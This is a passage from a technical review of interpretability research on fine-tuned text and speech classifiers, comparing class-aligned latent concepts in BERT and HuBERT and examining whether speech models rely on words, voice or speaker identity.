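Collapse on the training data also doesn't necessarily carry over to new inputs. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found no collapse on the validation images of an ImageNet classifier, and none on the training images either when random mirroring kept training accuracy below 100%. Other researchers disagree about how general this is. Durrani and colleagues clustered training sentences, so their class-aligned groups may be tighter than the groups that new reviews would form.

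### What survives inside a class

Even a classifier that passes the tests for collapse can retain distinctions between inputs that share a label. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a network on the merged labels until NC1 and NC2 indicated collapse. The last-layer vectors formed five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes.

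To measure this, Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It assigned over 93% of test images to the correct original class, about as many as the same kind of network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes. They also appeared early in training, before the merged labels had much effect, so the network seems to separate inputs by content first and pull them together by label later.

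When the merged classes were naturally similar, the network kept only the larger differences between them. Within a class of vehicles, for example, it mixed bicycles and motorcycles together but kept them apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Yang and colleagues saw the smaller clusters in two families of network but not in a third, VGG, so the result also depends on the architecture. All of these networks were trained from scratch on images. A pre-trained text network starts with far more structure and usually gets much less training on the labels, so finer distinctions should survive at least as easily, though this is an inference.

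This explains how a sentiment classifier can have hundreds of groups for two classes. Fine-tuning pushes inputs apart along the line between the classes, and ordinary fine-tuning stops well before the other variation disappears. Ward's method or K-means, set to produce 600 groups, will divide each class by whatever differences remain, such as subject matter or grammar. These smaller groups can be more informative than the class they belong to, because they reflect differences that don't come from the labels.

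The class alignment is much weaker evidence. The gradient at the last representation depends only on the head's weights, the predicted probabilities and the label, not on how the network arrived at its prediction. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which networks trained on randomly assigned labels still collapsed. A network that had only memorised which reviews were labelled positive could therefore produce clean positive and negative groups on its training data.

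## Do speech classifiers form class-aligned concepts as text classifiers do?

Speech classifiers seem to form class-aligned concepts too, at least for sentiment. In 2025, Ersoy and colleagues compared a large BERT and a large HuBERT, both fine-tuned for sentiment, and found groups aligned with the output classes in the final layers of both. This fits the gradient argument, which doesn't depend on whether the input is text or sound.

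BERT's groups were fairly evenly split between positive and negative, but HuBERT's were mostly positive. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that spoken sentiment depends more on tone of voice, which makes negative reviews harder for a speech model. That explanation doesn't fit very well with the recordings they used.

### From frames to words

HuBERT's frames don't show where words begin or end. To get word vectors, Ersoy and colleagues used the Montreal Forced Aligner, a program that takes a recording and its transcript and works out when each word starts and stops. They then averaged the frames inside each word:

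ψ(w) = (1/n) × Σ_t ψ_t

The sum is over the n frames between the start and end of the word w. If "dull" lasts from 0.40 to 0.70 seconds, it covers fifteen 20-millisecond frames, and its vector at each layer is the average of those 15 frames' vectors.

The aligner takes the words from the transcript, so a group's word list contains the words the voice read out, which may differ from what HuBERT recognised. If HuBERT confused "dull" with "doll", the group would still list "dull".

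Averaging also discards the order of the sounds. This probably matters most in the early layers, where a frame mainly reflects the sound at that moment. In the upper layers, the whole word can often be identified from a single frame. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, trained a linear probe on the twelve-layer pre-trained HuBERT to predict which of more than 8,000 words a single frame came from. Accuracy peaked at just over 90% in layers 9 and 10.

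A probe could do this by recognising a few neighbouring sounds, so Huo and Dunbar removed that information. They fitted a regression that predicts each frame's vector from its phoneme (its speech sound) and subtracted the prediction, which is roughly the same as subtracting the average vector for that phoneme. The pattern across layers barely changed. Removing information about runs of three phonemes lowered accuracy on words of three to six phonemes, but in layers 9 and 10 the probe still did much better than guessing the most common word for each run. Averaging frames therefore shouldn't lose much information in the layers where class-aligned groups appear.

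Ersoy and colleagues used K-means to cluster the vectors into 600 groups per layer and set a 90% threshold for a match. They write that they "filter out representations that appear at least 10 times". Taken literally, this would remove every common word from the groups, including frequent negations such as "not", which matter for sentiment. Ersoy and colleagues may have meant the reverse.

### Four networks before fine-tuning

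The team first looked at four pre-trained networks. BERT handles only text and HuBERT only speech. SpeechT5 and the translation model SeamlessM4T handle both, so the team analysed each of them twice, once with text and once with speech. The team matched the groups to word endings, parts of speech, phrase types and semantic tags, using the score that averages alignment and coverage.

In text models, groups match these categories from the first layers. Matches for word endings come early, and those for grammar and meaning peak in the middle layers. In speech models, hardly any groups match in the early layers. Matches appear in the middle layers and peak in the upper ones. SpeechT5 is a partial exception because its text side doesn't follow the pattern of the other text models. Ersoy and colleagues attribute this to its shared encoder, which is trained to represent speech and text similarly.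 Lee, Liu and colleagues studied three multimodal models in *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* and found that speech and text representations grow more similar over the layers, except in the first layers, which specialise in one type of input.

Much of the early difference comes from the input. BERT's input vectors already put the occurrences of "walked" together, and a group made of a few past-tense verbs counts as a match. HuBERT has to distinguish words from audio before it can group them this way. Averaging may add to the difference, since "-ing" is only part of the sound of "compelling" and the rest dilutes it.

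Ersoy and colleagues conclude that speech models allocate less capacity to linguistic categories because they also have to represent phonetics, prosody and differences between speakers. A low matching score is weak evidence for this. If the vectors differ most in sound, the groups will follow sound even when the vectors also contain grammatical information. Some of HuBERT's groups clearly do follow sound, such as one made up of names ending in "-ton". Huo and Dunbar cite a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that words that sound nearly alike had much more similar vectors than synonyms did. They point out that a similarity computed over all dimensions can hide information that a smaller set of dimensions represents very well. The same is true of the distances K-means uses.

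In both kinds of model, the matches decline in the last layers. For speech, Ersoy and colleagues suggest a shift from phonetic and word-level patterns to broader cues, such as tone of voice. But phonetic information doesn't fade in HuBERT. Huo and Dunbar's probe for phonemes improved from 70% in the first layer to 87% in the last three. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) also reports that phonemes are easier to recover in HuBERT's deeper layers. I think the matches more likely decline because the last layers serve HuBERT's pre-training task, which is to predict the group number of a hidden frame, which represents a unit of sound. That would favour phonemes over words in those layers, and it fits with word identity peaking a few layers earlier.

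### Sentiment in large BERT and HuBERT

For the sentiment comparison, Ersoy and colleagues used the 24-layer versions of BERT and HuBERT. BERT's input was the text of SST-2, and HuBERT's was SST2-audio, the same items converted to speech with the synthesiser XTTSv2. Groups aligned with a class begin to appear only in the final layers of each network, which is some evidence that fine-tuning produced them.

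The location also fits findings on large speech models. *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering* (2025) uses vectors from layer 21 of such models because that layer captures word information well. A sentiment classifier that relies on words would have little to sort by class in much earlier layers.

Ersoy and colleagues connect HuBERT's shortage of negative groups to its accuracy:

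| | Negative sentences | Positive sentences | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.21% | 94.98% | 94.1% |
| HuBERT | 87.48% | 93.31% | 90.4% |

HuBERT trails BERT by 5.7 percentage points on negative sentences and 1.7 on positive ones. Ersoy and colleagues don't say which sentences they tested on. The figures can't come from the full standard SST-2 development set, which has 428 negative and 444 positive sentences. Getting 374 of the 428 negative sentences right would give 87.38%, and 375 would give 87.62%, but neither matches the reported accuracy.

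On a test set of about that size, the gap on negative sentences would have a standard error of about 2 points, so it would be hard to attribute to chance. The gap on positive sentences could easily be due to chance. The asymmetry, which is the difference between the two gaps, is 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. This estimate assumes that the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, but they probably misclassify some of the same sentences, which would make the true standard error somewhat smaller. Still, the evidence that HuBERT is worse overall is much stronger than the evidence that it is worse at negative sentiment in particular.

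Accuracy on one class also depends on the classifier's decision threshold. Adding a constant to HuBERT's negative score would make it label more sentences negative, raising its accuracy on negative sentences and lowering it on positive ones, without changing its representations. HuBERT may therefore just be biased towards predicting "positive".

This kind of error may not even produce fewer negative groups. Suppose HuBERT's groups follow its predictions, and it is given 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences. It labels 933 of the positive sentences and 125 of the negative ones as positive, so only 88% of the sentences it labels positive are positive. It labels the other 875 negative sentences and 67 positive ones as negative, so 93% of those are negative. At a 90% threshold, the typical negative group would match its class, but the typical positive group would fall just short. If 56%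 of the sentences are positive, as in SST-2's training data, the figures are about 90% for the positive label and 91% for the negative. We wouldn't expect mostly positive groups in either case.

The errors could also have the opposite effect. Negative sentences that are hard for HuBERT to classify could lie between the classes and form mixed groups, leaving fewer negative groups. But HuBERT classifies seven out of eight negative sentences correctly, which should leave plenty of sentences to form negative groups.

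### Does prosody explain it?

Ersoy and colleagues argue that text has clear cues to sentiment, such as negations and emotional words, whereas speech relies more on prosody (pitch, loudness, rhythm and intonation), which may be harder to pick out without a lot of labelled speech. This is plausible for ordinary conversation, where "Great, another sequel" can be praise or a complaint depending on how someone says it.

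In SST2-audio, however, the sentiment label depends on the words. Human judges rated the written phrases, and a synthesiser with no access to the ratings later read them aloud. It might read a gloomy sentence in a flatter voice, but that cue could only come from the text. The recordings also contain every negation and emotional word that BERT receives, so if HuBERT misses the sentiment of "not funny", the information it missed is in the spoken word "not".

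The explanation also doesn't account for why only negative sentiment should be harder to recognise. Speakers convey enthusiasm with their voices too, so a dataset without natural prosody should have the same effect on praise.

The text model does better on SST-2, but audio gives better results when the voice matters. *SpeechSense* (2026) tests models on fine-grained attitudes that speakers express mainly through how they talk. The best model given audio reached 56.95% accuracy, compared with 26.76% for the best model given only text. HuBERT also learned from the voice in *SpeechSense*. After fine-tuning, it and two other speech encoders rose from near chance to between 42% and 45% macro-F1, a measure that gives every attitude equal weight.

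Prosody could still explain the errors, because HuBERT learned from recordings of people, whose voices often match what they are saying. A synthetic voice that reads a complaint pleasantly might therefore make the model more likely to predict "positive". But fine-tuning on tens of thousands of such clips should train HuBERT to give little weight to a pleasant tone. One test would be to synthesise the negative reviews again in a flat or irritated voice and see whether the errors decrease.

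### Other possible causes

HuBERT has to recognise the words before it can classify their sentiment, and it sometimes gets them wrong. In *SpeechGLUE*, Ashihara, Moriya and colleagues (2023) used a speech synthesiser to read out SST-2 and the other GLUE tasks. To check that the recordings were intelligible, they trained recognisers on top of several speech models. These got between 13% and 18% of words wrong, averaged over all but one very small task. HuBERT's error rate on SST2-audio could be higher or lower, since Ersoy and colleagues used a different synthesiser and updated the network's weights.

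A single error can matter a lot because many items are so short. Ashihara and colleagues' 67,347 training clips average about 3.6 seconds (66.5 hours in total), while the development clips, which are whole sentences, average 6.6 seconds. Hugging Face's copy of SST-2 includes "redundant concept" and "cold movie", both labelled negative. A listener who misses the first word of either has no other clue to its sentiment.

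Recognition errors could affect negative reviews more if those reviews depend more on negation. Someone who dislikes a comedy may well write "not funny" or "isn't funny", whereas few people praise a film as "not boring". The "n't" in "isn't" is short and often unstressed, and a model that misses it will classify the complaint as positive. This would produce errors in the direction that Ersoy and colleagues observed, without involving prosody. This is only a guess, but it is easy to check because QCRI has released the recordings and both classifiers. If it is right, HuBERT's extra errors on negative sentences should occur mostly in those that contain a negation.

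Pre-training probably matters as well. The large HuBERT learned from 60,000 hours of speech, which at 150 words a minute comes to about 540 million words, roughly a sixth of what BERT learned from. HuBERT also learned to predict sounds, so it had less reason to learn what the words mean. Ashihara and colleagues measured the difference by freezing each network and training the same small head on top of it:

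| Frozen network | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| BERT, base | 90.5% |
| BERT, large | 90.3% |
| HuBERT, base | 73.3% |
| HuBERT, large | 81.0% |
| Phonemes only, no pre-trained network | 62.0% |
| Always guessing the more common class | 50.9% |

HuBERT clearly provides more than a list of the sounds in a sentence, but large HuBERT trails large BERT by 9.3 points. In Ersoy and colleagues' study, the gap was 3.7 points after fine-tuning. The two studies used different voices and test sentences, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but fine-tuning seems to make up for a good part of HuBERT's initial disadvantage.

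The classification heads may also differ, but Ersoy and colleagues don't describe them. If they used the usual CLS head for BERT and averaging for HuBERT, training pushed only HuBERT's last-layer word vectors directly towards their class. This could change how many groups match a class in each network, though it doesn't by itself favour positive groups. Averaging also gives long words more weight. If "not" lasts 10 frames and "compelling" lasts 30, "compelling" counts three times as much in the average and could outweigh the negation, unless attention has already carried the negation into the frames for "compelling".

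Another possibility is that HuBERT's groups partly reflect which clip the words come from. All the words in a recording share its pace, pitch and loudness, and fine-tuning with a head that averages their vectors pushes them all in the same direction. These vectors may therefore lie closer together than those of the words in a written sentence. Groups drawn from only a few clips would then often match a class by chance, more often the positive class because it is more common. With 56% positive items and four clips per group, chance alone would produce more than twice as many positive groups as negative ones. The early layers show few matches, so this can't be a general property of the recordings, but the effect could grow in the last layers as fine-tuning pulls each clip's vectors together. Shuffling the labels would show how many of HuBERT's positive groups match by chance.

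The simplest explanation may be that the split between positive and negative groups varies a lot between classifiers. Ersoy and colleagues report on only one HuBERT and one BERT. Durrani and colleagues' smaller BERT had more negative groups in 2022, and their ALBERT had more positive ones, although both classified text. The large BERT in the 2025 study was balanced, but that study also used a different clustering algorithm and a lower threshold, so the size of the network may not be the reason. Because text classifiers vary this much, one lopsided HuBERT is little evidence that speech and text classifiers differ.

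### What a fairer comparison would need

A fairer comparison would start by training each network several times, to show how much the balance of groups changes when only the random starting point differs. If some HuBERT runs produced mostly negative groups, the difference between the speech and text results would not need an explanation specific to speech.

The networks should also have the same kind of head. Ashihara and colleagues' design is a good example. For both speech and text, their head takes a weighted mix of all the layers, averages it over the whole input, and classifies the result. They also gave the text models the same wording that the synthesiser had received, with symbols removed and abbreviations such as "i.e." written out. They kept the pre-trained networks frozen, so a study of fine-tuning would have to use the same head while updating the pre-trained weights.

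To separate errors in recognising words from errors in understanding them, researchers could add a third classifier, a BERT fine-tuned and tested on automatic transcripts of the same recordings. If it also lost accuracy mainly on negative sentences, misrecognised words would be the likely cause. If it did about as well as BERT does on the original text, the problem would lie in how HuBERT processes words that a speech recogniser can identify.

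The groups need better controls, including clustering the pre-trained HuBERT's representations of the same clips, using equal numbers of positive and negative items, and using whole sentences instead of overlapping fragments. Reporting how many words the groups of each class contain would also help.

None of this would test the prosody explanation, because that requires recordings in which the speaker's voice carries part of the meaning. Ideally, the same sentence would appear with both labels, spoken once sincerely and once sarcastically, so that the words alone would not reveal the label. A HuBERT fine-tuned on such recordings might form class-aligned groups that don't depend on which word was spoken, with "great" in both a positive and a negative group.

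Huo and Dunbar (2026) and *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) study the pre-trained HuBERT network, so they don't count class-aligned groups. In November 2026, *What is NeuroX?*, QCRI's project page for this line of research, listed no speech study later than Ersoy and colleagues'.

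## Do fine-tuned speech classifiers use the words or the voice?

A class-aligned group is harder to interpret in a speech model than in a text model. If a group in BERT contains only words from positive reviews, BERT must have grouped them based on the text. In a speech model, the same group could form because the recordings share favourable words, because the speakers sound pleased, or because most recordings come from one person who mainly read out praise. Neither the matching rule nor the group's word list shows which of these happened.

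HuBERT's polarity concepts on SST2-audio probably depend on the words, since the synthetic voice adds no sentiment. It is harder to tell with recordings of real people, because someone who says "I love it" usually sounds as if they do. To separate the effects of words and voice, researchers have to hold the voice constant or make it contradict the words. So far they have mostly done this for models' predictions, not their latent concepts.

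### The same words in a neutral voice

In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) removed the emotion from the voice while keeping the words. They used the large version of wav2vec 2.0, which is built much like HuBERT but pre-trained to pick the true hidden stretch of sound from a set of decoys. Their models predict three ratings instead of a class: valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how excited the speaker sounds) and dominance (how in control the speaker sounds). The training clips came from MSP-Podcast, a collection of natural speech that people had rated on seven-point scales.

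The team compared two versions of the model. In the fine-tuned version, training updated the transformer layers and the head. In the frozen version, training updated only the head, which averages the last layer's frames and applies a linear layer. The team then transcribed the podcast clips automatically, had a synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice, and compared the models' predictions for the synthetic speech with the ratings of the original clips.

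They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). For human ratings x and predictions y, it is

CCC = 2 · cov(x, y) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

where cov is the covariance, σ² the variance and μ the mean. A perfect match scores 1. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC penalises predictions that are too high, too low or too close together. Suppose people rate three clips 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a model predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is only 0.6 because the predictions vary too little. If every prediction were 0.2 higher, it would drop to about 0.38.

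| Test recordings | Model | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original podcasts | Fine-tuned | .745 | .634 | .635 |
| Original podcasts | Frozen | .696 | .592 | .400 |
| Neutral synthetic speech | Fine-tuned | .041 | .386 | .048 |
| Neutral synthetic speech | Frozen | .014 | .015 | .024 |

Without an expressive voice, both models lose nearly all their ability to predict arousal and dominance. The fine-tuned model still predicts valence with a CCC of .386, so it must be using the words. An earlier system cited by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues scored about the same (.377) on the original recordings. The words probably contribute more than this result shows, because the automatic transcripts got 34.7% of them wrong.

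The team write that fine-tuning the transformer layers was crucial for good valence predictions, but their results on the original podcasts show a much larger gain for dominance than for valence. The frozen model's scores, listed as .592 for valence and .400 for dominance, may have been swapped. Either way, the frozen model predicts valence fairly well from real speech and hardly at all from neutral speech, so it relies mostly on the voice. Fine-tuning raised valence agreement by .37 on neutral speech and by .04 on real speech, or .23 if the scores were swapped. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore rely on quite different cues.

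The CCC of .015 doesn't mean that the frozen layers contain no information about words, because the same pre-trained network needs very little fine-tuning to become an excellent speech recogniser. A linear head on the averaged last layer couldn't extract valence from that information. The synthetic voice may also have lowered the CCC by shifting all the predictions or bunching them together.

Human ratings show a similar division between words and voice. In *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen, 2026), small networks predicted listeners' ratings of Finnish conversations and monologues from different sets of features. The text features came from transcripts, and the audio features from standard acoustic measurements and ExHuBERT. ExHuBERT is a HuBERT model fine-tuned on emotion datasets that included no Finnish,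 so it was unlikely to capture the meaning of the words.

| Features | Valence (CCC) | Arousal (CCC) |
|---|---|---|
| All text features | .266 | .196 |
| All audio features | .213 | .686 |
| Best combination | .428 | .688 |

Voice alone predicts arousal about as well as any combination of inputs, but voice and text together predict valence better than either alone. The best combinations also use a person's rating of the other dimension, so the .428 for valence depends partly on human arousal ratings. On average, adding the other rating raised the valence score by only about .03, much less than the gap between .428 and .266. The text-only figure is also somewhat low, since a single text feature set, the output of a Finnish sentiment classifier, reached .315. The extra text features seem to have made the small network worse.

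### The negation shortcut

A model can use words without understanding how they combine. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this with sentences from CheckList, a toolkit that fills templates such as "That was a dreadful flight" with negative, neutral and positive words. They had the synthesiser read the sentences in the same neutral voice. The fine-tuned model's average valence predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

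| | Negative word | Neutral word | Positive word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | .412 | .509 | .588 |
| Word in a sentence | .395 | .565 | .692 |
| Sentence with a negation | .372 | .450 | .509 |

The predictions follow the sentiment of the words. Intensifiers and reducers, such as "really" and "somewhat", made little difference. Negation lowered predicted valence for negative, neutral and positive phrases, but only the drop for neutral phrases was statistically significant. For negative phrases, negation should have raised predicted valence, since "That was not a dreadful flight" is more positive than "That was a dreadful flight".

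The team suspect that the model learned a shortcut from its training data, where clips with more negations tend to have lower valence ratings (a correlation of −.142). Negations are almost uncorrelated with arousal and dominance. A model that treats "not" as a sign of unpleasantness would do slightly better on podcasts but get "not dreadful" wrong.

They also trained probes to predict the number of negations in a clip from each layer. Fine-tuning cut the probes' error by up to 70% relative to the frozen model, so negation became much easier to read from the layers. The error for most other properties barely changed, although it rose by as much as 150% for clip duration. The model also tended to underestimate the valence of real clips with more negations (a correlation of .132 between the number of negations and the shortfall).

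The training loss could produce most of that last correlation, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. The loss was based on the CCC, which rewards predictions that vary as much as the ratings do. With an agreement of .634, this stretches the predictions to roughly 1.6 times the spread the evidence supports and exaggerates the effect of every cue, including negation. A rough calculation suggests that this alone would produce a correlation of about .10.

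The sentence scores also don't fit a pure shortcut. If "not" only subtracted a fixed amount, all three columns would fall equally, but the drops are .023, .115 and .183. A fixed penalty of about .115 plus a weak reversal of the word's sentiment would fit better. The differences are so noisy that the shortcut is plausible but unproven. Testing a few hundred pairs like "bad" and "not bad" would help settle the question.

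This kind of shortcut could also mislead someone interpreting latent concepts. For example, a group containing "not", "never" and their neighbours might match the negative class at 95% and look like evidence that the model understands complaints.

### The training recordings matter

Training favors using the words only if they help predict the labels. In *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, Combei (2025) points out that they can't in some emotion datasets, such as RAVDESS, where actors speak the same sentence in several emotions. On MELD, which uses dialogue from the TV series *Friends*, Combei got a weighted F1 score of 51.5% from automatic transcripts and 49.3% from audio. Human transcripts raised the text score to 60.9%. A speech classifier trained on MELD could therefore improve a lot by learning to use the words.

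Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, tested systems on speech in which the words and the voice express different emotions. They used GPT-4.5 to write 104 sentences, such as "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", and three synthesisers to produce each one in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices. The systems they tested included an emotion classifier fine-tuned on ESD, a dataset whose speakers read the same sentences in each emotion.

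This classifier seems to have used only the voice, as its training data would lead us to expect. On sentences with emotional wording, its answer matched the voice 46% to 53% of the time and the words 27% to 33% of the time. It rarely answered "neutral", one of the four possible answers, even for neutral sentences. If it ignored the words and spread its answers over the other three emotions, it would still match the words about 30% to 33% of the time.

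Four general-purpose models that accept speech and answer in text relied on the words instead, although the prompt told them to ignore the words' meaning. When a sentence named an emotion, their answers matched it 80% to 100% of the time, while their accuracy at identifying the emotion in the voice was close to chance.

A drop in accuracy on conflicting speech is harder to interpret. In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on top of a frozen HuBERT. It got 80.1% on ESD but only 32.9% on 378 synthetic clips such as "I love it. Another spreadsheet." in a gloomy voice. They attribute the drop to the conflict between tone and words. But the same classifier got only 34.4% on Emo-Emilia, which it also hadn't trained on and which has no deliberate conflict, so most of the drop could come from unfamiliar recordings.

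### When the speaker gives the answer away

Speaker identity can inflate accuracy too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested seven emotion classifiers twice, once with the same speakers in the training and test data and once with new speakers in the test data. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points with new speakers. A classifier built on a frozen wav2vec 2.0 lost the least accuracy, between 6.9 and 25.7 points.

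Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that the classifiers memorise speakers. Every actor in these datasets performs every emotion, so knowing who is speaking doesn't reveal the emotion, but a classifier can still learn how each actor performs anger. Some of the original studies also made altered copies of their clips before splitting the data, which put near-duplicates of training clips in the test set. The largest drop came on a dataset with only four speakers, where holding some out leaves very few voices to learn from.

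A speaker's identity is a much better clue to the label when each speaker has only one label. In depression datasets, all of a person's recordings usually have the same label, so recognising the person is enough to predict it. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed between 62% and 67% with features that made speakers almost impossible to identify, and was substantially higher only with features that preserved identity.

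In such a dataset, a "depressed" group could consist of three people's voices and still match its class perfectly. Researchers who cluster speech vectors should therefore report how many speakers each group includes and check whether new speakers with the same label fall into it.

### Which layers change, and for which task

Fine-tuning changes what a speech network's layers represent, and the change depends on the task. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, studied wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition. They averaged the frames in each word to get one vector, sorted the vectors into 5,000 groups with K-means, and measured how much knowing a vector's group narrows down the word. In a 24-layer network before fine-tuning, this measure was highest in layers 12 to 18. Later layers became more like the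 input again, which suits the pre-training task.

Fine-tuning reversed the decline. The top layers changed most, and groups in layers 19 to 24 became better at identifying words. Measures of word meaning didn't improve nearly as much, probably because a recogniser can spell a word without encoding its meaning.

Pasad and colleagues then tested whether the pre-trained top layers are a poor starting point for recognition. They reset the last one to three layers of a 12-layer network to random values before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of labelled speech, resetting reduced the share of words the network got wrong from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, the share fell only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

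Different properties become prominent for other tasks. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in MelHuBERT, a variant of HuBERT, in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*. For each phone (speech sound), they listed the neurons that were often among the most active 1%. They made separate lists for male and female speakers and for low, middle and high pitch, and used silhouette scores to measure how tightly the lists clustered. Fine-tuning the network to identify speakers made the gender and pitch clusters much tighter, but fine-tuning it to recognise phones barely changed the phone clusters, perhaps because pre-training on units of sound had already separated them well.

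The speaker classifier also used these neurons. When Lin and colleagues erased the output of the neurons specific to female voices, the classifier's error rate rose by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. Erasing the output of those specific to male voices raised the error rate by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women.

Training on words can make a network worse at recognising emotion. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports that adding recordings of isolated words with their transcripts raised a general audio model's keyword-spotting accuracy by 76 points but lowered its emotion accuracy from 35% to 21%. A short round of training on CREMA-D, a much smaller set of acted emotional speech, then raised emotion accuracy to 51%. Keyword accuracy fell by only five points, so the model could learn to recognise emotion while keeping most of its ability to recognise words.

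Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, may have a similar problem. *Behind the Scenes* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to recognise anger, happiness, neutrality and sadness in IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted dialogues. The team froze Whisper's weights and trained a head and small LoRA adapters. With one large version of Whisper, accuracy averaged across the four emotions was 77.4%, compared with 58.2% when they trained only the head. In that head-only setup, the largest versions did worse than the medium one. Ma and colleagues suggest this may reflect a conflict between recognising speech and recognising emotion.

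To see where the decision forms, they applied the trained head to every layer's vectors, using 100 clips. In the adapted network, agreement with the final answer rose sharply from about layer 27 and was nearly perfect at the top. Plots also showed the emotions forming separate clusters in deep layers, more clearly with larger adapters. This resembles the late appearance of class-aligned groups in BERT and HuBERT. The method itself causes some of the late rise, though, because the head was trained on the last layer and may incorrectly decode information that earlier layers encode differently.

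The study doesn't show whether those clusters follow words or voice. Ma and colleagues describe emotion recognition as a task that depends on the voice, but they didn't test this. They kept training and test speakers apart, but with IEMOCAP that may not prevent a network from relying on familiar words. *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (2024) reports that IEMOCAP dialogues from the same script are very similar, which matters especially for systems that use text. A network could be trained on a line spoken by one actor and recognise the words when another actor speaks them in the test.

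### Looking for separate features

If words and voice activated different features inside a network, researchers could check which features a classifier uses. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of HuBERT and Whisper, without fine-tuning either network for a classification task. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with about 50 active per frame.

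Some features respond to the sounds of words. In the last layer, features tied to particular phonemes were enough to label 89% of HuBERT's frames and 92% of Whisper's correctly. Others respond to the voice, including features for laughter, sighs and whispering. HuBERT's whispering features are in layers 1 to 5, and the best had an F1 score of only 0.6. This fits *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026), which found that pitch and stress can be decoded from the low layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, while phoneme identity in HuBERT is found in the upper-middle layers.

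The early features are also the least reliable. Aparin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder from a different random start and counted how many features had a close match. In HuBERT, about 7% of features had one in layer 1, 29% in layer 4 and 70% in layer 10. The paper's summary figure of over 50% holds only for the later layers. A feature for whispering in layer 4 might therefore not reappear if someone retrained the autoencoder.

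Voice properties can also be spread over many features. A few hundred to a few thousand features were enough to classify accents and emotions about as well as the full set, but the team had to remove about 2,000 to erase accent. They suggest that accent depends on several cues, including phonemes and intonation. Emotion probably does too, so there may be no small set of "voice" features to remove.

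*From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech and found features that correlate with hand-crafted acoustic measurements. This suggests that the model represents qualities of the voice. But those qualities also vary among healthy speakers, so a feature could correlate strongly with an acoustic measurement and still mostly reflect who is speaking.

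## Do the classifier's predictions depend on the concepts found?

A network's vectors can contain a concept that plays no part in its predictions. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, compare the problem to ice cream and sunburn. Hot weather increases both, so ice cream sales predict sunburn well, but banning ice cream wouldn't prevent it. Similarly, a positive review can produce several features in a classifier's vectors, and the classification head may respond to only one of them. Clustering can find any feature that moves the vectors far enough apart. To learn which features the prediction depends on, a researcher has to change them and see whether the prediction changes too.

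### Taking a concept out

Researchers call the removal of a concept from a representation ablation. They usually stand for the concept with a vector v, such as the average of a group's members, and remove the part of the representation h that lies along v:

h′ = h − [(h·v) / ‖v‖²] v

What remains is at right angles to v, which is why the operation goes by the name of orthogonal projection.

Suppose a review has h = (3, 1), and the head's weights are (1, 0.2) for the positive class and (−1, 0.2) for the negative class. The scores are 3.2 and −2.8, so the positive class gets a probability of 99.8%. If a concept lies along the first axis, removing it leaves (0, 1). Both scores are then 0.2, and each class gets a probability of 50%.

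Removing the second axis instead leaves (3, 0), with scores of 3 and −3, and the probability doesn't change. The second number adds the same 0.2 to both scores, so the concept is present in h but doesn't affect the prediction. A probe could still read that number easily from h, and an algorithm might even group reviews by it.

Because BERT's head receives only the last layer's CLS vector, most ablation experiments change that vector.

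### Adding words to the input

In 2022 Durrani and colleagues tested dependence without touching the vectors. They took each word in a class-aligned concept, put it in front of each sentence that the network had assigned to the other class, and counted how often the prediction flipped:

F = flipped predictions / (words in the concept × sentences)

A concept with 40 words and 100 sentences gives 4,000 altered sentences, so 1,800 flips would make F 45%. For each class, they used a small held-out set to choose the five concepts with the highest F, then averaged their results on the test set. The table gives the range over the last three layers.

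| Network | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Harmless to toxic | Toxic to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41–44% | 41–45% | 42–65% | 7–11% |
| XLM-R | 42–43% | 30–34% | 39–69% | 7–10% |
| ALBERT | 69–77% | 70–74% | 65–91.5% | 0% |

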